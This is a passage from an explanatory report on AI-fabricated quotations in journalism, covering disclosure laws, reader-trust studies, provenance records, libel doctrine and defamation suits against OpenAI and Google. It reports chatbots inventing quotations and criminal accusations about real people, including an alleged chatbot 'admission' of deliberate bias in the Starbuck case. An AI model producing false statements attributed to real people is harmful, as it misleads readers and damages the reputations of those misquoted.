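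New York's NY FAIR News Act, as introduced in February 2026, would require a disclaimer on news content substantially produced by generative AI. An employee with editorial control would also have to review the content before publication. The bill would require both steps, whereas in the EU human review can remove the need for a label. Any American law that forces newspapers to print a statement could be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects the press from government interference.

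Press regulators have mostly applied their existing standards to AI. In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, IPSO, which regulates most large British newspapers, holds publishers responsible for AI content and expects prompt, prominent corrections of significant inaccuracies. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the smaller British regulator Impress, advises publishers to use AI accurately and transparently. Under rules like these, a false quotation is a breach whether or not the article carries an AI label. Norway's press complaints body similarly ruled against Nettavisen for printing an AI-generated quotation.

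In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists has drafted the first revision of its ethics code in 12 years, chiefly because of AI. The draft has 967 words, 73 more than the current code (Noveck, 2026, *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*). The society can't enforce the code, so the revision will matter only where editors adopt it.

### Labels and readers' trust

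Publishers have a commercial reason to say little about their use of AI, because labels can make readers trust an article less. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon tested this in *Or They Could Just Not Use It?* by showing 1,483 people in the United States AI-generated news articles, some labelled and some not. On average, participants found the labelled news less trustworthy, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. The loss of trust was concentrated among people who already trusted news more and knew more about journalism.

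Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain for *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024). Labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. People seemed to assume that AI had done all the work. A short explanation of what the AI did, such as "AI translated this article and an editor checked it", should therefore lower these ratings less than "AI-generated" does.

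Not every experiment found that disclosing AI use put readers off. Gilardi and colleagues had 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland rate extracts from human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated articles. Participants rated the quality of all three about equally. After learning how AI had been involved, those who had read the AI-assisted or AI-generated extracts were more willing to continue reading the article than those who had read the human-written ones, perhaps out of curiosity, but they were not more willing to read AI-generated news in future.

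Many engaged readers want journalists to disclose their use of AI, even though disclosure may lower these readers' trust. In a survey by Trusting News, an American project that advises newsrooms, about 94% of more than 6,000 respondents wanted disclosure. The respondents came from the audiences of ten participating newsrooms and chose to take part, so the figure is probably too high for the general public.

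Staying silent about AI use avoids a loss of trust only if nobody finds out. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI lost trust, and lost even more when someone else exposed them. The experiments covered situations such as teaching and job applications, so the size of the effect may differ for newspapers. Detectors have made exposure more likely, and the Hausmann and Druckenmiller disputes both began with readers who recognised the style.

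Outlets also have better reasons than fear for not disclosing AI use. Spelling checkers, transcription programs and search engines now contain AI, so readers would learn almost nothing from a label on every article. Tofel asks where to draw the line between following Microsoft Word's advice on a sentence and having AI condense a draft. A sensible rule would require disclosure of uses that could change what readers are relying on, such as drafting, translation and summaries of sources. Most outlets were far from labelling too much in 2025, when only seven of 200 AI-flagged newspaper articles carried any disclosure.

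Toff and Simon also found that most of the loss of trust disappeared when a labelled article came with a list of the sources used to generate it. Besides reassuring readers, the list gives them somewhere to check the article's claims.

### What a signed record can prove

A provenance record accompanies a text or quotation and shows where it came from and how it changed. The best-known standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its records, called Content Credentials, are used mainly for photographs and video.

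A camera or editing program first creates a record of facts about a file, such as its creation date and whether AI changed it. It then computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's exact contents, and adds it to the record. Finally, it signs the record with a secret digital key belonging to the company or person responsible. Anyone with the right software can compute the hash again and check the signature. If anyone has since altered the file, even by one comma, the hashes will differ.

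A signed record of where a file came from suits a photograph better than an article. A PDF can contain one, but readers often copy a paragraph into an email or a social media post, where the record may not survive, and retyping the words always loses it. A missing record therefore isn't evidence that a text is fake.

A signature on a complete article could still help readers spot a false byline. If a broadcaster signed everything Christiane Amanpour wrote for it, readers could check whether an article under her name came from that broadcaster. A signature could also show whether a web page had changed since publication. With a signed, dated copy of Scott Shambaugh's blog post, the reader who wondered whether he had edited it could have checked.

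But Ars Technica could also have signed its own article, and the signature would have been valid even though Shambaugh never said the words attributed to him. C2PA's designers acknowledge this limit. The standard is meant to show who made a claim about a file and whether anyone has tampered with it, not whether the claim is true. An AI label has the same weakness, because readers would have learned how the words got there but not which ones were false. A label promising human authorship would not have prevented Jayson Blair's fabrications either.

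A record attached to each quotation would be more useful inside a newsroom. The editing system could store the quotation's exact words, speaker and place in the transcript. If a later AI edit changed "did not plan" to "failed to plan" inside the quotation marks, the system could warn the editor. Someone would still have to check the quotation against the recording when the reporter first added it.

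### Evidence attached to a single quotation

Readers can check a quotation themselves if the outlet publishes evidence beside it. What they can check depends on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What a reader can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | Whether the words are on the page | The page may change or disappear |
| Link to a saved copy | Whether they were there on a given date | The page itself may misquote the speaker |
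| Recording with a timestamp | The words, the voice and the sentences around them | Someone may have cut or faked the recording |
| Full transcript | The whole conversation | The transcript may contain errors or the wrong speaker's name |

An ordinary link is easy to add and is usually enough for a written source. Modern browsers also support links that scroll to a chosen phrase and highlight it, so a reader can find a quotation in a 200-page council report without searching for it. If the phrase isn't on the page, the browser highlights nothing, and a second link to a saved copy lets the reader check whether it used to be there.

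A timestamp to a recording is stronger evidence of what someone said than a transcript alone. A reader who hears the flood engineer's whole sentence can tell if a newspaper has cut the admission or credited it to the mayor. If a council meeting is on video, the newspaper can just link to the right minute. Poilievre's supposed remark about "turncoats" would have been hard to publish with a timestamp, because the reporter would have had to find it in the speech first.

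The main benefit of requiring a link for every quotation is probably the effort it takes to supply one. Few readers will follow the links, but a reporter who has to provide them can't rely on a chatbot's summary, and an editor can open them before publication. An AI tool could also supply a link, so the rule works only if a person opens it and finds the quoted words.

A full transcript gives readers the most context but takes the most work to publish, because someone has to correct it, remove private details and check that it does not expose a confidential source. Some people will also speak less freely if they know that every sentence will appear online. For a sensitive interview, an outlet can keep the recording, let an editor hear the quoted passage, and tell readers when and how the person spoke to the reporter.

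## Legal liability and editorial responsibility

Most of the false quotations in the known cases broke newsroom rules but probably no law. Libel law protects reputation, so a person may have no grounds to sue over an entirely invented quotation if it does not harm their reputation.

### When a false quotation is libel

Jeffrey Masson's suit against Janet Malcolm produced the leading American decision on false quotations. The case concerned six passages that did not match more than 40 hours of taped interviews. A lower court had ruled that the Constitution protects an altered quotation if it is a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this rule because it would let journalists put words in people's mouths without fear of liability. It also rejected Masson's proposal that any deliberate change beyond grammar and syntax should count as false. Instead,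 it held that a deliberate change counts as false only if it materially changes the meaning.

| What Malcolm printed | What Masson said on tape | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior colleagues saw him as an "intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "much too junior" to be seen with | Yes |
| He would have made Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was "priceless", and he and a friend would have "great parties" at the house | Yes, though this was a closer question |
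| He chose his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| He didn't know why he had put an insulting remark in a lecture | He put it in because he believed it was true | Yes |

Malcolm also edited another passage misleadingly. Masson had said that a colleague urged him to keep quiet about losing his job because silence was honourable, would save face and might get him reinstated. Malcolm kept only the appeal to honour, so Masson's reply that the colleague "had the wrong man" made him seem unwilling to behave honourably. The Court thought a jury could find this defamatory too.

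A public figure must also prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Lawyers call this "actual malice", although it does not require spite. A writer is reckless only if they seriously doubted the statement or were well aware that it was probably false. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence, meaning that the writer took less care than a reasonable journalist would.

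This requirement decided Masson's case. According to Middle Tennessee State University's article *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the case went through two jury trials after the Supreme Court's ruling. The second jury found that some of the statements were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless.

Justice Byron White disagreed with the majority's test. He thought a writer who puts words in quotation marks, knowing that the speaker never said them, has already lied. Under the majority's rule, he complained, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." White's view is closer to what readers expect of quotation marks, but it would rarely help someone misquoted by a chatbot, because a reporter who trusts the tool doesn't know the words are false.

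### An AI quotation that nobody checked

If a chatbot changed the flood engineer's admission to "We failed to plan for this flood", a libel claim would probably fail, because the engineer did admit to poor planning. But if the chatbot wrote "I knew the wall would fail and told nobody", it would clearly change the meaning by turning the admission into a confession of serious misconduct.

If the engineer counts as a private individual, the reporter's failure to compare the sentence with the transcript is good evidence of negligence. A public figure would have to show what the reporter believed, and a reporter who sincerely trusted the chatbot would have a strong defence. The awkward result is that a reporter who never opens the transcript is safer than one who notices the discrepancy and prints the sentence anyway.

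Knowing that language models sometimes invent quotations probably isn't recklessness by itself, because it differs from doubting a particular sentence. The case for recklessness would be stronger if the tool had displayed a warning that it could not open the file, or if the reporter had already found invented quotations in its output. Peter Vandermeersch was in that position after he noticed AI-generated quotes in two of his articles. The Supreme Court relied on similar circumstantial evidence against Malcolm, who had the tapes, was not on a tight deadline and had told her editor in chief that all the quotations came from the tapes.

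Defamation claims over many of the known false quotations would fail at an earlier stage. The sentences that Ars Technica attributed to Scott Shambaugh were too bland to damage his reputation. Pierre Poilievre's supposed remark about "turncoats" misstated his position, but insulting members who change sides does little harm to an opposition leader's reputation. Lisa Feldman Barrett might have a better argument about the views on emotion that Steven Rosenbaum's book attributed to her, since the Court accepted that a false quotation could injure a scholar's reputation. She would still have to prove that he was at fault.

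The Court left open whether The New Yorker and the book publisher Knopf were liable for Malcolm's alterations or only for their own conduct. Masson said he had told the magazine's fact-checker about errors before publication, though she disputed his account. Knopf published the book knowing he had complained. Editors who receive such a warning and print the quotation anyway will find it harder to argue that they had no reason to doubt it.

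English law is harder on publishers in that claimants don't have to prove the publisher was careless. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that claimants must show serious harm to their reputation. The publisher then has to establish a defence, for example that the statement was true or that the publisher reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. That belief would be hard to call reasonable if nobody had checked the chatbot's quotation.

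### Invented interviews and borrowed names

In April 2023, the German weekly Die Aktuelle advertised the "first interview" with the racing driver Michael Schumacher since he suffered a severe brain injury in a 2013 skiing accident. AI had produced the interview, which the magazine admitted only at the end of the article, according to Jedikovska's *German magazine in £170k payout over AI-generated Schumacher interview*. The publisher, Funke, apologised two days after publication and dismissed the editor, Anne Hoffmann. It later paid the family 200,000 euros, which a family spokeswoman confirmed in May 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Schumacher's family win compensation for AI interview* (2024).

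Die Aktuelle knew that the interview was fake, so checking the quotations would not have prevented its publication. Funke settled, so no court decided whether the interview was unlawful, but the family had a good case. German law protects people against invented statements even if the statements do not damage their reputation. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, a former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an interview she had never given.

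Britain has a narrower right against false attribution. Section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people the right not to have a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work falsely attributed to them as its author. They do not have to prove harm to their reputation, and the right lasts until 20 years after their death. The politician Alan Clark used it in 1998 against the publisher of London's Evening Standard, which had printed spoof diaries under his name and photograph. The column named its real writer, but the judge found that this was not prominent enough to stop many readers from being misled. Admitting only at the end of an interview that it was fabricated would probably be inadequate for the same reason.

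Section 84 is well suited to cases where an article or book is published under the name of someone who didn't write it. It is less likely to help someone misquoted in a single sentence, which may be too short to count as a literary work. American copyright law gives writers no equivalent right, which is one reason Jane Friedman had so much trouble when Amazon sold books falsely attributed to her.

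Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, in New York on March 11, 2026, bringing privacy claims over Grammarly's use of journalists' names. *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors* describes the suit as a proposed class action, so a judge must approve it before she can represent others. Grammarly's "Expert Review" tool gave paying users AI-generated feedback "inspired" by named people, including Stephen King and Steven Pinker, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026), Angwin recalls learning about the tool from a newsletter by Casey Newton, another journalist whose name it used. The company has withdrawn the tool.

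Angwin's claim avoids the main obstacles in libel law because it depends on whether the company used her name commercially without permission, not on whether the feedback made her look bad. A victory would help people whose names companies use to sell AI-written advice, but it would do less for someone misquoted in a news story, since American laws on the commercial use of names generally exempt news reporting.

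### Suing the company that made the tool

The first important American ruling on a chatbot's false statements arose after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but after further requests it produced a summary accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

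Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the Georgia court's three reasons. First, a reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen its warnings, would not have taken the accusation as fact without checking. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Knowing that a product can make mistakes is not negligence in itself, and he had not challenged an expert's evidence about the company's efforts to reduce them. Third, he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

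The ruling is a weak precedent because it comes from a trial court and Walters gave up so much of his case. It is even less reassuring for newspapers, because if Riehl had printed the accusation, his readers would not have seen ChatGPT's warnings. Walters could have sued Riehl and his publisher, and Riehl's knowledge of ChatGPT's errors, which helped OpenAI, would have counted against him. Tedone expects the harder cases to involve false statements that the media or social networks repeat.

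Two American suits against Google have got further. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault, stalking and joining the attack on the US Capitol. He lists 22 allegedly false answers from August to October 2025, all given after he had complained publicly and written to the company's lawyers. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The decision does not establish that Google defamed him, because Delaware courts at this stage assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and ask only whether the plaintiff could win. Google had also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI answer can be defamatory.

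Part of Starbuck's evidence is the chatbot's own output, which he alleges included admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls this a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice. The judge would not rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The theory seems weak, because a chatbot that can invent a criminal record could also invent these admissions. Starbuck's complaints are better evidence because they could show that Google knew about the problem, though the judge had not seen which statements his letters to Google's lawyers identified as false.

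James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google for defamation over AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above search results. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14 alleging that the false statements about him continued until at least late September, and Google had not answered it as of October 15.

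Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta ended without a ruling. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) says he dropped it, and PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Meta settled and gave him an advisory role on bias in its AI.

A German court has gone further than any of the American ones by holding Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court found the Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, and that Google is contesting the ruling. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects such rulings to make AI search tools more cautious about naming businesses they can't clearly identify. This caution would reduce false accusations,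 but it could also lead the tools to omit true information.

### Who is responsible inside a newsroom

Emily Bell of Columbia University's Tow Center, one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted, argued in her CJR essay about him that "there's little accountability in blaming a chatbot." Vandermeersch called his own conduct wrong, but he also said that he had fallen into "the trap of hallucinations", which suggests that someone else was responsible. He chose the tools, chose not to open the originals and added the quotation marks.

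Bell also blames publishers for believing too readily that technology companies want to help journalism. She quotes the Irish Times columnist Fintan O'Toole, who concluded from the affair that there is no effective "responsible use of AI" in this type of journalism. O'Toole suspects that the search for one is really about cutting jobs and raising profits.

He is persuasive about Vandermeersch's method, because a commentator's job is to read a report and decide what matters in it, and someone who reads only a chatbot's summary has skipped that work. But he goes too far if he means reporting in general, because a tool that finds a sentence in a long recording and plays it back makes a quotation easier to check. His suspicion about motives also doesn't explain these errors, since Vandermeersch was writing his own newsletter and had no newsroom staff to cut.

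The opposite view is that AI is an ordinary tool and whoever uses it is responsible for the result. Stanley Druckenmiller took this position when he compared AI to a calculator. The comparison is poor because AI, unlike a calculator, can alter what it is given to make it read better. The principle is still sound for quotations, because a reporter can check the words against the source without knowing how the model works.

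Editors, publishers and toolmakers can share responsibility with the user for a fabricated quotation. At Ars Technica, Benj Edwards bears most of the blame because only he had both the blog post and ChatGPT's version in front of him. But his editors could have asked for the source of each quotation, and the publisher could have required them to. OpenAI controls how often ChatGPT rewords a passage and whether it makes the change obvious. Edwards's failure to check doesn't excuse the others. The toolmaker's share of the blame is larger if it sells the product as a way to extract exact quotations, and smaller if a user pastes text into a general chatbot for another purpose.

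The Schumacher case shows that a publisher can share the blame even when an editor plainly did wrong. Hoffmann decided to print the interview, but a Munich labour court found her dismissal disproportionate. Jedikovska reports that Funke had talked to Schumacher's family about ending its coverage of him in return for a lower payment, but had not told Hoffmann. She kept running stories about him. Funke was appealing against the court's decision in 2024.

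Dismissing a reporter can be a fair penalty without preventing the same mistake from happening again. If another reporter at Ars Technica fell ill, pasted a blog post into a chatbot and copied the answer, Edwards's dismissal would not stop the false quotations from reaching readers. The site's ban on using AI to extract quotations might stop them, but an editor who checked the source would be more likely to catch the mistake. The Chicago Sun-Times's new standards for licensed material are more useful than a dismissal for preventing a repeat, because they apply no matter who writes the next supplement.

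Harsh penalties may also discourage journalists from admitting errors. Vandermeersch kept quiet about two articles for months, and a reporter who expects to lose a job over one bad quotation has more reason to do the same. A newsroom could be more lenient with reporters who promptly admit errors than with those who conceal them, and still dismiss someone who ignores repeated warnings.

### What a correction can repair

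Most false quotations are not libel, so a correction is often the only remedy for the person misquoted. It can replace the false words with real ones, and the person can show it to an employer or colleague who believed the quotation. For this to work, the publisher has to state plainly in the correction that the person never said the false words.

Asking for a correction can also affect which damages a plaintiff can seek. Walters could not seek punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia law requires for such damages.

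A correction can't reach everyone who read the original, and it doesn't change copies on other sites or in printed books. People who do see it may remember the quotation better than the denial. Bell's essay describes journalists' constant low-level anxiety that "an offhand remark" will define them in countless AI biographies. An invented remark could do the same.

A correction's effect on later AI answers depends on whether the model draws on its training text or a web search. A model trained on the false quotation may keep repeating it after the outlet corrects the article, until the company retrains or replaces the model. A tool that searches the web can find the corrected page if the outlet has kept it online and the search doesn't return an old copy instead. The correction should put the denial in the same sentence as the false words, because AI summaries can drop the context that shows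 who said what.

Correcting a source may not help if the model invents the false statement itself. Keene's complaint alleges that Google cited Wikipedia for its claim that he was serving a life sentence, although the Wikipedia article did not say so and therefore had no such error for him to correct.
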